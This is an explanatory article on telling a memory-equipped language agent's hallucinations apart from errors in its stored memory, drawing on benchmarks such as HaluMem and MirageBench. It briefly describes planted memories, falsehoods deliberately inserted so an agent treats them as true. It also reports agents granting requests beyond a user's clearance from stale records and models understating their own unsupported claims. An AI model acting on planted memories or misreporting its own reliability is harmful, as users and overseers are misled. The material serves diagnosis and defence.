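# Telling a language model's hallucinations from errors in the memory it was given

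## How an agent's memory works and the two ways its answer can go wrong

A large language model carries nothing over from one conversation to the next. It can draw only on its trained weights and its context window, the text it reads before it writes, and a new session starts with none of the old conversation in that window. Developers who want an assistant to remember a user's job, diet or holiday plans therefore attach a store outside the model, usually a database of short notes in ordinary language. When a question comes in, software picks out a few notes that seem relevant and gives them to the model along with the question. A retrieval-augmented agent is any system in which a language model uses text fetched from an outside store to answer or act. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini have their own memories, and products such as Mem0, Zep and LangMem let developers add memory to an agent they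 are building.

An agent with memory can give a wrong answer because the model invented something or because it accurately repeated a note that was wrong or out of date. The user sees a confident false statement either way, but the remedies have little in common. A stronger model may invent less, but it will probably still repeat the same bad note.

### From conversation to answer

*HaluMem* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for memory systems, describes the process with notation for each step. The input is a conversation D, a list of turns that each pair a user message with the assistant's reply. In the extraction step E, a language model reads D and writes down the facts worth keeping, one plain-text entry per fact. The update step U checks the new entries against those already stored and changes or deletes old ones. The result is the memory M. When a question q arrives later,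 the retrieval step R picks the entries in M that are relevant to q, and the answering model A reads them and writes the answer y.

```
M = U(E(D))
R = R(M, q)
y = A(R, q)
```

(The letter R stands both for the search and for what the search returns.)

One language model, the writer, extracts, summarises and rewrites the memories. Another, the reader, answers from whatever entries are retrieved. The writer and reader may be the same model. Retrieval, the step between them, is usually a similarity search, in which software turns the question and every entry into lists of numbers and returns the entries whose numbers are closest to the question's. Retrieval seldom generates text, which is why Chen and colleagues leave it out when they grade the separate operations.

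Other researchers divide the chain slightly differently. *MemFail* (Garg, Song and colleagues, 2026) counts three operations (summarise, store, retrieve) and treats answering as separate from the memory system. *MemDoctor* (Jiang, Liao and colleagues, 2026) counts four stages (write, update, retrieve, answer) and keeps every earlier version of each record. These differences matter less than what the reader model receives. In most of these systems, it receives only a derived memory, which is a summary or extracted fact that a model wrote from the source record (the original message or document). Many systems also run consolidation, in which a model merges or rewrites existing memories into new ones, so the sentence the reader model receives may be several rewrites away from anything the user typed.

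In full, y = A(R(U(E(D)), q), q), and an error at any step can produce the same wrong y. The extraction step may have recorded something false, the update step may have left an old value in place, the search may have missed the right entry, or the reader may have had everything it needed and still answered wrongly. Memory systems are usually scored by the share of answers that match a reference answer, and Chen and colleagues point out that this score doesn't show where an error began. An answer may also be marked wrong when the memory system made no error. The list of error types in *MemTrace* (2026) includes two that lie outside the memory system: the benchmark's reference answer was wrong, or the automatic judge marked an acceptable answer as a mistake.

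Jiang and colleagues call a stage faulty when its input contains a fact the question needs and its output does not, and they treat the earliest faulty stage as the source of the error. They studied 467 wrong answers from a system running on Qwen3-VL-4B, a small open model, over conversations that mix text and images. For each one, they replaced one stage's output with a correct version and checked whether the system then answered correctly. They could identify the source of 394 errors, of which 34% began in retrieval, 18% in writing, 10% in updating and the remaining 38% in the answer stage. Saying that the model made up the answer would therefore have been wrong in most of these cases. The proportions come from one small model on one benchmark and will differ elsewhere.

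### Two questions to ask of an answer

An answer is grounded when the retrieved memory the model was reading supports it. Whether that memory is true to its source and still current is a separate question, so a grounded answer can still be false.

| | The memory is true to its source and current | The memory is wrong or out of date |
|---|---|---|
| **The memory supports the answer** | Right answer, provided that retrieval fetched the record the question needs | Memory-borne error |
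| **The memory does not support the answer** | Hallucination by the reader model | Both have failed: usually a wrong answer that matches no record, now and then a right one by luck |

A memory-borne error is a wrong answer that accurately repeats, or correctly follows from, a wrong or outdated record. Hallucination here means only a wrong claim by the reader model that the material it was given does not support.

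The definition specifies "wrong" because an unsupported claim can be true. Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) give an example in *HalluLens*. A document in the prompt places the 2024 Summer Olympics on Mars, the user asks where the games took place according to the document, and the model answers Paris. Paris is correct, but they class the answer as a hallucination because it contradicts the document. Conversely, if a model whose training data ends in September 2023 answers in December 2024 that the latest Summer Olympics were in Tokyo, the answer is false, but they don't count it as a hallucination because it agrees with the training data. If the outdated information came from a memory store instead of the training data, the Tokyo answer would be a typical memory-borne error.

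### A trip budget, six ways

An invented example illustrates the cells of the table. In March, a user tells a travel assistant that the budget for a trip to Lisbon is $1,200, excluding flights. In April, the user raises it to $1,500, still excluding flights. A good memory system would then hold one record, which gives the Lisbon budget as $1,500 excluding flights.

The first example is a lossy summary. In March, the writer model saves "Lisbon trip budget: $1,200" but leaves out that the budget excludes flights. The user then finds a $450 flight and asks how much that leaves for hotels and food. The agent says $750, but the correct answer is the full $1,200. A check on the reader model's reasoning would find no error, because the subtraction is right and the record supports the answer.

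A stored value can also be stale. Suppose the writer saves the March figure correctly, including the detail about flights, but the update step fails to replace it in April. When the user asks for the budget in May, the agent says $1,200, which was correct until April. This error belongs in the same cell as the lossy summary, but fixing it requires the April message rather than the March one.

A wrong retrieval is harder to classify. Suppose the store holds the correct Lisbon record and also a correct record of a $600 budget for a weekend in Denver. The search returns the Denver record and the agent answers $600. The memory is true and current, and in a sense it supports the answer, but the answer is false. This case is why the top left cell of the table has a proviso. If the search instead returns nothing useful, and the reader model supplies a typical figure for a week in Portugal when it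 could have answered "I don't know", the answer is a hallucination that follows a retrieval failure.

The agent can also simply invent a figure. Suppose the memory store is correct, the search finds the right record, and the record in the prompt gives the budget as $1,500 without flights. The agent answers that the budget is $1,800, of which $300 is for insurance, although nothing in the material mentions insurance.

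The memory and the reader model can both fail in the same answer, as when the search returns the stale $1,200 and the agent says $900. Correcting only the record may not fix the answer, because the reader model may still misreport the corrected figure. Fixing only the reader model would give the user $1,200, which matches the record but is still wrong.

The last case makes a system look better than it is. The search returns the stale $1,200, the reader model garbles it, and the answer happens to be $1,500, which an automatic grader scores as correct. This can happen only by luck with a private number, but it will happen more often with public facts, because the model can supply the right answer from its training despite a bad record, as with Paris.

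An agent's memory can cause errors even when the records in it are true. *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (2026) examines 355 failures by an agent with a memory on tasks it had solved three times out of three without one. In 70 of them, the agent followed a memory that was wrong. In 41 it applied a valid memory outside the situations it was meant for, in 45 it misused a memory, and in 28 it missed a better one. The other 171 had no link to memory. A language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, assigned these labels, so the exact split is uncertain. But by its count, wrong memories account for 70 of the 184 failures linked to memory, and checking only whether a record is true would miss the rest.

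### How a record comes to be wrong

The writer model loses information when it shortens text. Garg and colleagues give the example of "I am deathly allergic to peanuts" turning into "allergic to peanuts", which is still true but no longer tells a cook how severe the allergy is. One of their test sets targets the loss of a condition, the same fault as in the trip budget. In it, a short essay mentions that a man named Sylas draws elaborate maps only if he has just finished a negotiation. A system that stores "Sylas draws elaborate maps" will answer yes when asked whether he would draw one after meditating. A memory can also lose the uncertainty in the original. In Kwon's tests in *Manufactured Confidence* (2026), Mem0 turned the remark that a user had mentioned Alice's promotion into the unqualified statement that Alice's clearance is admin.

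A stale memory was true when it was written but no longer is. The store may have received a correction and failed to apply it, as when a user says that Dan now hates pizza and the entry "Dan likes pizza" survives, or it may never have received one. Kwon built short sessions in which Alice starts as an administrator and later loses the role. When the conversation mentioned the change, both Mem0 and LangMem updated the record, and an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 granted none of the requests that exceeded Alice's actual clearance. When the change happened elsewhere and never reached the memory, both products kept the old role as a plain fact, and the agent granted 69% of those requests with Mem0 and 75% with LangMem. The tests were constructed and very small, with four sessions per condition and four requests per session, but it takes little evidence to show that a store can't update a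 fact when it never receives the correction.

Fabricated memories have no true source. They can start with an assistant's mistake in the conversation. Chen and colleagues show an exchange in which the assistant wrongly recalls that the user's friends Linda and Mark were supportive. The user replies by thanking Linda and Joseph, but the memory system stores Mark's name. The assistant's mistake had become part of D, and the writer model treated it as something the user had said. Overgeneralising can also produce a fabricated memory, though less obviously. *MemGuard* (Ha, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who mentions that a friend took ibuprofen for a headache and felt better. A writer model that overgeneralises stores the claim that ibuprofen is effective for headaches and leaves out the warning that it can trigger symptoms in people with asthma.

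A planted memory is a falsehood that someone deliberately puts into text the agent will remember, so that the agent will treat it as true. *What to Keep, What to Forget* (2026) observes that a single planted memory biases later retrieval just as a single bad conclusion of the agent's own does. The reader model receives both as sentences in its prompt and cannot tell them apart.

An investigator can detect some of the four kinds of memory error by comparing the record with its source. This works for a lossy memory, because the source contains the missing condition, and for a fabricated one, because the source lacks the invented claim. A stale memory matches the old message, so only a newer message can reveal the error, and in Kwon's second condition the store has no newer message. A planted memory may also match its source, because the source is the false statement. The error in that case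 is that the system trusted a source it had no reason to trust, which *MemSecBench* (2026) lists separately from whether the remembered content is accurate.

### When the writer model is the one that invents

A language model writes most of these bad records, and some of them began as hallucinations. If the writer model makes up a figure of $1,800 in March and the reader model repeats it in May, the March error is a hallucination in the ordinary sense, but the May answer is a memory-borne error. The classification depends on whether the error entered before the memory store or after it, so a single model that does both jobs can make either kind.

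Ha and colleagues sorted wrong answers on LoCoMo, a benchmark of long conversations, into two groups. In the first, the conversation contained the right answer and the system missed it. They traced 63.8% of these errors to retrieval. In the second, the conversation never contained an answer and the system gave one anyway. They traced 97.7% of these apparent inventions by the reader model to the writing stage, where unsupported or overgeneralised content had entered the store and made the question look answerable. Their method assigns each error to the earliest stage that failed, so it doesn't count the reader model's failure to reject a flimsy record. A rule that divided responsibility among the stages would give a figure lower than 97.7%.

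How long an error lasts also depends on where it occurs. An invented answer does harm once, unless someone saves it. A wrong record stays in memory, where the agent can use it as evidence for later answers. When Jiang and colleagues deliberately wrote wrong values into the records of a system running on Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, 97% of the resulting wrong answers cited an altered record in support. A citation therefore shows where the agent got a claim, but not whether the claim is true.

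### The dispute over the word

These errors have no settled names. In *No AI memory benchmark tests what actually breaks*, Hendrickson argues for two terms, hallucination and memory corruption. Hallucination is a failure of the model, which generates content with no basis in its input. Memory corruption is a failure of infrastructure, in which the stored data is wrong and the model retrieves it faithfully. Hendrickson develops a memory product, Neotoma, and took up the question after ChatGPT misreported his workout history and he could not tell which failure had occurred.

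Chen and colleagues call both kinds of error hallucinations. They define memory hallucinations as fabricated, outdated, conflicting or wrongly retrieved memories, and generation hallucinations as unsupported or false outputs, and they hold that the first often cause the second. A survey by Lin, Ning and colleagues (2025), *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations*, defines memorization hallucinations as cases where an agent assumes its memory is accurate without checking and so relies on outdated, fabricated or conflated content. This definition places part of the fault in the agent's trust in its memory. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) classifies fabricated facts as memory hallucination but puts stale facts in a separate category, temporal obsolescence.

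Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, explain why sensible people disagree so widely. They argue that any verdict of hallucination depends on three choices that usually go unstated: what serves as the reference for truth, which part of it the model can see, and which source takes precedence when two conflict. In the example of the stale Lisbon budget, "$1,200" is true if the reference is the store, but false, and therefore a hallucination, if the reference is the whole conversation, even though the reader model was never given the April message.

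Hendrickson's split is more useful for finding a fault because it sends the investigator to the right component, but his labels are less apt. He attributes corruption to infrastructure and says that better prompts will not fix it, yet he also says that summarising by language models makes it worse. A writer model that drops "without flights" has failed at a language task, and a better prompt might well have kept the phrase. Labelling errors by whether they arise before or after the memory store avoids this problem.

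The definition of "hallucination" affects published figures. *HaluMem* defines the hallucination rate for question answering as the share of questions that a system answers with fabricated or incorrect information. An agent that correctly repeats an outdated $1,200 from its memory therefore raises the rate as much as one that invents $1,800.

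## What can be learned from a single answer

An investigator with a suspect answer usually also has the question and the entries the search returned. With these, the investigator can find out whether the reader model invented something, but not whether the entries were true.

### Checking an answer against the retrieved text

In a grounding check, a checker (usually a second language model) splits the answer into separate claims, each short enough to be true or false by itself. It then decides whether the retrieved text supports each claim. The score is the share of claims that pass.

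```
supported share = supported claims / all claims in the answer
```

An agent that repeats the stale March entry from the Lisbon example answers that the budget is $1,200, excluding flights. The checker finds two claims in this answer, one about the amount and one about the flights. The entry supports both, so the answer scores 100%, although the user has since raised the budget to $1,500.

The same check on some other answers gives these results:

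| Entry the search returned | Agent's answer | Supported claims | Is the answer true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,200 excluding flights (stale) | $1,200, excluding flights | 2 of 2 | No |
| $1,500 excluding flights (current) | $1,500, excluding flights | 2 of 2 | Yes |
| $1,500 excluding flights (current) | $1,800, excluding flights, with $300 of it for insurance | 1 of 3 | No |
| $1,200 excluding flights (stale) | $1,500, excluding flights | 1 of 2 | Yes, by luck |

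The false answer in the first row scores as high as the true one in the second, and higher than the lucky one in the last.

A better checker wouldn't fix this, because it would still receive only the answer y and the retrieved entries R. Suppose one user raised the budget in April and another never did, but both stores hold the $1,200 entry. Both searches return it and both agents repeat it, so one answer is false and the other is true. The checker has no basis for scoring them differently, since y and R are the same in both cases. The cases differ only in the conversation D, which the checker never receives.

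A pass therefore shows that the reader model stuck to the material it was given. It doesn't show whether the entry was true and current, or sometimes even whether it was the right entry. In the earlier example, the agent answered $600 because the search had returned the budget for Denver. A checker that compares only the figure with the Denver entry will pass this answer, but one that first writes out the full claim, "the Lisbon budget is $600", will fail it because the entry is about another city.

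A fail shows that the reader model added or changed something, though the answer may still be true, as in the last row of the table. The memory or the search may also be at fault. The entry may be stale, or the search may have left a gap that the reader model filled.

### How often the checker is wrong

Checkers make mistakes too. Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026), in *The Personalization Mirage*, measured one checker's error rate while testing how often language models make unsupported claims about their users. Their benchmark, MirageBench, gives a model three facts about an invented person and asks it to write something personal, such as a dating profile or a description of the person's apartment. The checker, Claude Opus 4.7, then sorts every claim in the response into one of four classes:

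- Grounded claims restate what the user said.
- Reasonable claims go one common-sense step further.
- Stereotype claims rely on what people in that job or group are supposed to be like.
- Fabricated claims have no basis in the three facts.

Sun and colleagues call the stereotype and fabricated claims over-inference. The checker also had a full profile of the person but used it only to flag contradictions, so a lucky guess that matched the profile still counted as over-inference. This is the right rule for a test of grounding.

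A human annotator labelled 400 of the claims without seeing the checker's verdicts. The verdicts matched the annotator's labels for 95.0% of the claims on whether the claim was over-inference, and for 89.8% on which of the four classes it belonged to. The sample took 100 claims from each class, so the error rate over the whole collection may differ a little, and with only one annotator, we can't tell how much two people would disagree. The 5% error rate is still a usable estimate, but it is more of a problem for a single answer than for a large batch. If the errors are independent, an answer with ten claims has about a 40% chance of at least one wrong verdict on over-inference.

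The score also depends on how much inference the checker allows. Across the 12 models that Sun and colleagues tested, an average of 25.9% of claims were grounded and 41.6% were over-inference, which leaves about a third in the reasonable class. A strict checker would count only the grounded claims as supported, or 26%, while a lenient one would add the reasonable claims and report 58%. Two such checkers could also disagree about the Lisbon agent, which subtracted a $450 flight from the $1,200 budget. Its entry had lost the words about flights, so a strict checker might object that the entry gives no basis for taking flights out of the budget, while a lenient one would accept the subtraction.

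The over-inference rate also varied with the kind of question. It was 57.8% when the models described the user's apartment and 27.0% when they chose a birthday gift, since a hobby the user had mentioned was often enough to choose one. Sun and colleagues designed these tasks to get the models to go beyond three facts, so the rates don't apply to an agent that looks up a budget.

### Whether the right answer was in the text

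An investigator who knows the correct answer can also check whether it was in the text the reader model received. Rajeshkanna and Sivadhanushya use this check in *Conversational Hallucination Drift*, a study for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, to separate two kinds of failure. In what they call confabulation, the model answers wrongly although the correct answer is in its context. In omission, retrieval has failed and the model says it could not find the answer. They argue that better retrieval can fix omission but will do little for confabulation. Their scheme has two further types, commission and distortion.

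Three annotators labelled every question in a test of an agent built on Qwen3-32B, which used LongMemEval, a benchmark of 500 questions about long chat histories. People can evidently apply these labels consistently, since the annotators' agreement had a Fleiss' kappa of 0.91, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Only 24.9% of the agent's answers were correct, so how often it made each kind of failure would be a poor guide to better systems.

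Confabulation in this sense isn't always hallucination by the reader model. Suppose the search returns both the March and April entries, and the agent answers $1,200. The context contained both the correct answer and the wrong one, so a grounding check would pass the reply. The update step should have removed the March entry, and the reader model should have used the later entry. The fault lies clearly with the reader model only when the context contained the correct answer and nothing that supported the wrong one.

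Other researchers have counted how often the evidence was present when an answer was wrong. The memory system in *ETAMem* (2026) retrieved the evidence but still answered wrongly on 14.8% of all questions in LongMemEval-S, the version of the benchmark with shorter histories. On questions about facts that had changed, it found the evidence every time but got 12.8% wrong. On LoCoMo, evidence was missing or incomplete in 60.4% of its errors. *Learning to Retrieve Missing Evidence for Long-Term Memory QA* (2026) attributes 87.1% of another system's failures on LongMemEval-S to reasoning and 3.2% to retrieval. On LoCoMo, it attributes 63.5% to reasoning and 27.2% to retrieval.

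Much of the difference comes from the benchmarks. A LoCoMo question draws on three or four turns of the conversation on average, compared with about 1.5 for a LongMemEval-S question, so a search has more chances to miss something in LoCoMo. The type of question also matters. In the second study, 14 of the 27 reasoning errors on LongMemEval-S concerned dates and the order of events, and none concerned a simple fact the user had stated in a single session. Each share describes one system on one test and is not a general rate at which language models misread their memories.

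It can also be misleading to call every error that follows a successful search a "reasoning error". In the system described in *LazyMem* (2026), a model edits the retrieved messages into a shorter text before the reader model receives them. Three annotators assigned each wrong answer to the first stage that failed. In the LongMemEval cases they examined, the search had missed nothing, but 13 of the 15 errors in the version built on a 4-billion-parameter model arose during editing, as did all seven in the 32-billion version. The smaller model kept the right messages but left out necessary details that looked minor. Someone who checked only whether the search had found the evidence would have attributed all 20 editing errors to the reader model.

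*LongMemEval-V2* (2026) uses a similar test, counting a reading error whenever the returned material includes the right source and the reader model still answers wrongly. It adds that the memory module is often partly responsible for these errors, because the module selects which excerpts to present and how to present them. To judge the reader model fairly, an investigator should use the exact text it received, after all selection and shortening.

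### When the agent says it doesn't know

Admitting ignorance can also be a wrong answer, and it gives a grounding check almost nothing to test. *EvalMem* (2026) describes a memory system that was asked what a bowl meant to someone and replied that the meaning was not specified. The reply agreed with the retrieved text, which didn't mention the meaning, but the fact was in the store and the search had missed it. When given the original passage, the same model correctly answered "art and self-expression". The first reply showed that the model lacked the fact, but not whether the fact had never been saved or the search had failed to retrieve it.

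Admissions of ignorance are still useful, because they at least prompt the investigator to check the memory the model was given. They may become rarer as systems improve. *Ground Truth First* (2026) compares several memory systems and finds that 93.9% of the most accurate system's errors were specific wrong answers rather than admissions of ignorance, against 62.7% for the least accurate. The most accurate system still gave the fewest invented answers overall, but its wording gave users little sign of when it was wrong.

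### Tracing an invented answer to the store

Ha and colleagues traced most of the reader model's apparent inventions to the writing stage, a result that depended on their tracing method. They took 300 wrong answers that existing memory systems gave on LoCoMo and had GPT-5.2 work through a fixed series of questions about each one.

When the conversation contained the right answer, GPT-5.2 traced the error by checking the retrieved text first and then the memory store. If a careful reader could have found the answer in the retrieved text, the error came from either the reasoning or the mix of retrieved entries, such as a misleading entry ranked above the correct one. If the answer was in the store but not in the retrieved text, the search had missed it. If it was not in the store either, the writer model had failed to save it, distorted it or not updated it.

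Where the conversation contained no answer, GPT-5.2 started with the whole store, went on to the retrieved text and considered the reader model last. The labels and examples for this group are as follows:

| Where the answer seems to come from | Fault | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The store | Fabricated entry | The user never mentioned a job, but an entry makes them a senior manager at Google |
| The store | Weak inference saved as fact | The user was stressed at work, and the entry records an anxiety disorder |
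| The retrieved text | Related entries with no answer in them | Entries about exercise and a check-up lead to the answer that the user's blood type is O+ |
| The retrieved text | Partial evidence stretched too far | An entry about a chronic condition leads to the answer that the user takes metformin daily |
| The reader model | General knowledge used for a personal question | The agent names a popular book as the user's favourite |
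| The reader model | Failure to notice that evidence is missing | With nothing retrieved, the agent says the user has two siblings |
| The reader model | Invented chain of reasoning | From a remark that commuting takes time, the agent concludes that the user prefers remote work |

GPT-5.2 used this series of questions when it placed 97.7% of the unanswerable cases at the writing stage, and the order of the questions helps to explain why the figure is so high. It was told to trace an answer to the store if any entry, even a loosely related one, could plausibly have prompted it. The retrieved entries are also in the store, so anything that connects an answer with the retrieved text also connects it with the store, and hardly any case should get past the first question. Taken literally, the instructions would assign even the blood-type answer to the writing stage because the entries about exercise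 and the check-up are in the store, although both entries may be true.

The 97.7% means that nearly every invented answer had something in the store that might have prompted it, not that nearly every one repeated a false entry. Human reviewers agreed with 93% of the detailed labels, which suggests that GPT-5.2 labelled the answers well but doesn't test the order of the questions. The 63.8% that Ha and colleagues attribute to retrieval comes from the other series, which starts at the retrieved text, so it isn't directly comparable with the 97.7%.

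A separate annotation supports a milder reading. Ha and colleagues found that in 66.6% of the unanswerable cases, weakly grounded memories of different kinds, such as a single event and a general fact, together made the question look answerable. Some of those memories may have been false, but others may have been true and irrelevant, in which case the reader model should have declined to answer.

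Checking the invented answer against the retrieved text before checking memory entries against the conversation would separate the causes better than the reverse order. The first step is an ordinary grounding check. If the retrieved text doesn't support the answer, the reader model hallucinated, whatever else the store contains. If the text does support it, the investigator compares the supporting entry with the conversation. If the conversation doesn't support that entry, the error came from memory. This second comparison requires the source record, which a grounding check on the answer alone does not use.

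### Asking the model about its own answer

Asking the model which of its claims have support would take less work. Sun and colleagues tried this in MirageBench. After each response, the model sorted its own claims into the same four classes that the checker used.

The checker tended to find more over-inference in models that reported less of it. Qwen3-8B classed 13.0% of its claims as over-inference, the lowest share of the 12 models, while the checker put it at 48.7%, the highest. Kimi-K2.5 reported 58.2%, and the checker found 43.1%. The rank correlation between the two measures was −0.60, where −1 would mean exactly reversed rankings. With only 12 models, the 95% interval is wide, from −0.90 to +0.06, so there may be no relationship. Sun and colleagues suspect that the models differ mainly in how strictly they label, with lenient ones calling almost any inference reasonable. Either way,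 a low self-reported rate is a poor reason to choose one model over another.

Self-reports are more useful for comparing answers from a single model. Sun and colleagues tested whether each model's self-reported rate could identify the responses where the checker found more over-inference than usual. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the models scored between 0.58 and 0.83, and nine of the 12 scored above 0.75. A developer could reasonably use self-reports to decide which of a model's answers to review first.

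The models also did much better when they only had to make inferences. When Sun and colleagues asked them to list what they could infer from the three facts and link each inference to its evidence, the checker judged only 0.7% to 4.6% of the inferences incorrect. This suggests that much of the over-inference comes from the writing task, since a letter of recommendation has to include praise.

Even a perfectly honest self-report has the same blind spot as a grounding check, because the model can compare its answer only with what it was given. The problem gets worse if the model's own guesses are saved to its memory. In a small trial with two invented users, Sun and colleagues had each model maintain a profile over eight rounds of conversation. GPT-5.5's profiles grew from an average of 18.5 inferred attributes after the first round to 125 after the eighth. Sun and colleagues had instructed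 the models to keep earlier attributes, so some growth was inevitable. But they saw no case in which a model withdrew an inference because the user had contradicted it. GPT-5.5 kept listing an "urban professional lifestyle" for one user even after that user described visiting a big city for the first time.

If the agent retrieved that profile in a later session and repeated the remark about city life, a checker comparing the two would find the claim fully supported. To keep stored guesses from being mistaken for facts, Sun and colleagues recommend that developers label each stored item as something the user stated, something the model inferred from linked evidence, or something it generated without any.

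### Looking at the model's internal activity

Researchers with access to a model's weights can also examine the computation that produced an answer. In *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails*, Guo, Lin and colleagues (2026) mapped this computation as an attribution graph for each of several thousand answers. Each point in the graph represents one token (a word or piece of a word) at one layer of the model, and each link shows how strongly one point contributes to another. To calculate the links, they replaced part of each layer with a transcoder, a simpler component that expresses the layer's activity as a small number of features. They also held the model's attention pattern fixed so that the contributions could be added together.

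Guo and colleagues ran Llama-3 8B on three benchmarks whose questions require evidence from several passages, and compared 500 correct answers with 500 wrong ones on each. The graphs of influence for correct answers had longer chains, denser links and a more even spread of influence across the tokens, while a few points dominated the graphs for wrong answers. On one of the benchmarks, MuSiQue, correct answers also depended more on the middle layers, where the model combines information from different tokens, and wrong answers depended more on the early layers. The graphs for Qwen-3 8B differed in the same way.

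A harder test mixed helpful passages with distracting ones. When the model answered wrongly, it tended to rely too much on the retrieved text and too little on the question, and it used passages that matched the question only on the surface. We would expect the same pattern from an agent that reads a question about Lisbon and answers from the Denver entry. Because that answer is based on the context, a lenient grounding check might well pass it.

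Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?*, applied similar methods to an agent's memory. They studied Qwen-3 models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters and two small Gemma-3 models, mainly with Mem0. They looked for features involved in each of three operations: writing memories, managing them (deciding whether to add, update, delete or keep an entry) and reading them to answer a question. They then used these features to guess which operation had caused a wrong answer.

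The procedure starts from an answer already known to be wrong. Mao and colleagues rebuild the prompt behind it and run the model again with 30 of the features associated with writing switched off, then do the same for managing and for reading. They attribute the error to the operation whose features, when switched off, most lower the probability of the original answer. On 193 wrong answers by Qwen-3 8B, this method agreed with the reference labels 76.2% of the time. DeepSeek, given the full record of each run, reached 73.1%, and a classifier trained on the model's internal states reached 67.4%.

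The lead over DeepSeek is about six of the 193 answers. The reference labels are also uncertain, since they come partly from a language model that agreed with human annotators 79% to 84% of the time. Mao and colleagues report that always naming the most common operation would score 51.0%, but by their own counts that operation, reading, accounts for 79 of the 193 failures, or 41%. Accuracy was 57.1% with the 4-billion-parameter model and 70.4% with the 14-billion one. Mao and colleagues suggest that the larger model spreads the computation over more features, so switching off 30 of them has less effect. These results don't show how the method would perform on the much larger models behind commercial assistants, and an outside investigator couldn't run it there without the weights.

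The method is more interesting as a possible supplement to execution logs than as a replacement for them. It needs only the stored memory and a few extra runs of the final step, so a developer could apply it to old failures. But it can trace a failure to only three operations. Mem0's similarity search is not one of them because it runs without a generative model, so no distinct set of features identifies a search that returned the wrong entry.

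Internal activity also doesn't show whether a memory is true. In another experiment, Mao and colleagues gave models prompts in which the memory contradicted their training. They found a pattern of activity connected with reliance on memory, and weakening it moved Qwen-3 8B away from the memory's answer. With the 14-billion-parameter model, they could shift the answer toward or away from the memory's. The pattern indicates how heavily the model is relying on its memory, but a model can rely as heavily on a false entry as on a true one. A conflict with training might at least raise suspicion about a memory of a well-known public fact, but the training contains nothing about a private budget for the memory to conflict with. If the user's April message never reached the travel agent, the writing, managing and reading all worked correctly, but the diagnostic would still have to attribute the error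 to one of them.

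## Grading each memory operation against a known correct record

Checking stored entries against the conversations behind them is slow with real users, because their histories are long and private, and no one has listed the facts worth saving. Benchmark designers instead invent a user, decide what is true of that user at each point in time, and then generate conversations that reveal those facts. They therefore know what a correct memory would contain after every session.

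After the March session, the store should hold $1,200 excluding flights for the Lisbon trip, and after the April session it should hold $1,500 excluding flights. The grader can therefore score the March extraction, the April update and the May answer separately.

### How HaluMem builds and grades a history

Chen and colleagues built their benchmark around 20 invented users. They gave each user a profile, planned a series of career events and changes of taste, and turned each event into a conversation and a list of memory points, the individual facts a memory system should save from it. The shorter of the benchmark's two versions has 3,467 questions and 14,948 memory points, 3,122 of which update an earlier fact. Each user's conversations run to about 160,000 tokens. The longer version keeps the same facts and questions but adds irrelevant exchanges about mathematics and general knowledge,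 bringing the total to about a million tokens per user.

The conversations also contain 2,648 traps, where the assistant mentions a false but plausible detail about the user and the user does not comment on it. A good memory system should leave these details out, because the user never confirmed them.

The memory system reads the sessions in order, and GPT-4o grades its work after each session that has something to test. The main measures of extraction are:

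```
recall     = memory points correctly extracted / memory points that should have been extracted
accuracy   = total score of the extracted entries / number of extracted entries
resistance = planted false details ignored / planted false details
```

Low recall means the system forgets, and low accuracy means it stores things the conversation doesn't support. In one example, a user says that a new fascination with parrots has changed their old dislike of them, and the system then saves "Dislikes parrots".

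The grader labels each required memory update correct, wrong or missed. It labels answers to questions the same way, where "missed" means the agent couldn't answer because the memory was absent. For both updates and answers, the three shares add up to about 100%.

### Where the systems failed on HaluMem

Chen and colleagues tested six systems, using GPT-4o to write all the answers. These are the results on the shorter version, in percent. Zep has no function that returns everything saved from a session, so it has no extraction score.

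| System | Recall | Accuracy of entries | False details ignored | Updates correct | Updates missed | Answers correct | Answers wrong | Answers missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MemOS | 74.1 | 59.6 | 44.9 | 62.1 | 37.5 | 67.2 | 15.2 | 17.6 |
| Zep | – | – | – | 47.3 | 52.3 | 55.5 | 21.9 | 22.6 |
| Mem0-Graph | 43.3 | 61.9 | 55.7 | 24.5 | 75.2 | 54.7 | 19.3 | 26.1 |
| Supermemory | 41.5 | 60.8 | 51.8 | 16.4 | 82.5 | 54.1 | 22.2 | 23.7 |
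| Mem0 | 42.9 | 60.9 | 56.8 | 25.5 | 74.0 | 53.0 | 19.2 | 27.8 |
| Memobase | 14.6 | 32.3 | 80.8 | 5.2 | 94.3 | 35.3 | 30.0 | 34.7 |

Most of the systems saved fewer than half of the facts they should have, and they also saved many entries that were not required. Entries that corresponded to a memory point were 86% to 92% accurate, so overall accuracy was low mainly because of the surplus entries. MemOS stored 71,793 entries for about 15,000 memory points and ignored fewer planted details than any other system.

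Wrong updates were rare, at 1.2% or less for every system, but Chen and colleagues warn against taking this as a strength, because few updates reached the stage where they could go wrong. Of the updates each system made, about 10% of Memobase's and 7% of Supermemory's were wrong, compared with under 1% for MemOS. Missed updates are the larger problem. They may leave the old value in place for the agent to repeat, although the score doesn't show whether the store still held the old value or had never held any.

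Chen and colleagues attribute most of the missed updates to extraction, since a system that never saved the old fact has nothing to update. Extraction can't be the whole explanation, because Mem0 and Supermemory had almost the same recall, yet Mem0 made 25.5% of the updates correctly and Supermemory 16.4%. Some of the gap may come from retrieval. To check an update, the grader looks at the ten entries that the system's search ranks as most relevant, so a correct new entry ranked eleventh counts as a missed update.

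Mem0's results on the longer version show how a failure in extraction affects later steps. With the irrelevant exchanges mixed in, it extracted 2,433 entries, down from 16,291, and its recall fell from 42.9% to 3.2%. Correct updates fell from 25.5% to 1.5% and correct answers from 53.0% to 28.1%. Two other scores improved. Mem0 ignored 87.7% of the planted details because it saved hardly anything. Its hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers, fell from 19.2% to 17.3%, which on its own would make Mem0 seem slightly more reliable, but missed answers rose from 27.8% to 54.6%.

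Memory accuracy predicts answer accuracy less well among the systems in the middle of the table. Supermemory, Mem0 and Zep made between 16% and 47% of the updates correctly, but all three answered between 53% and 56% of the questions correctly. The mix of questions probably explains much of this. Only 180 of the 3,467 questions are about a fact that changed, while 828 are about something the user never mentioned and 769 contain a false premise. An agent with an empty memory can get the 828 right by saying it doesn't know.

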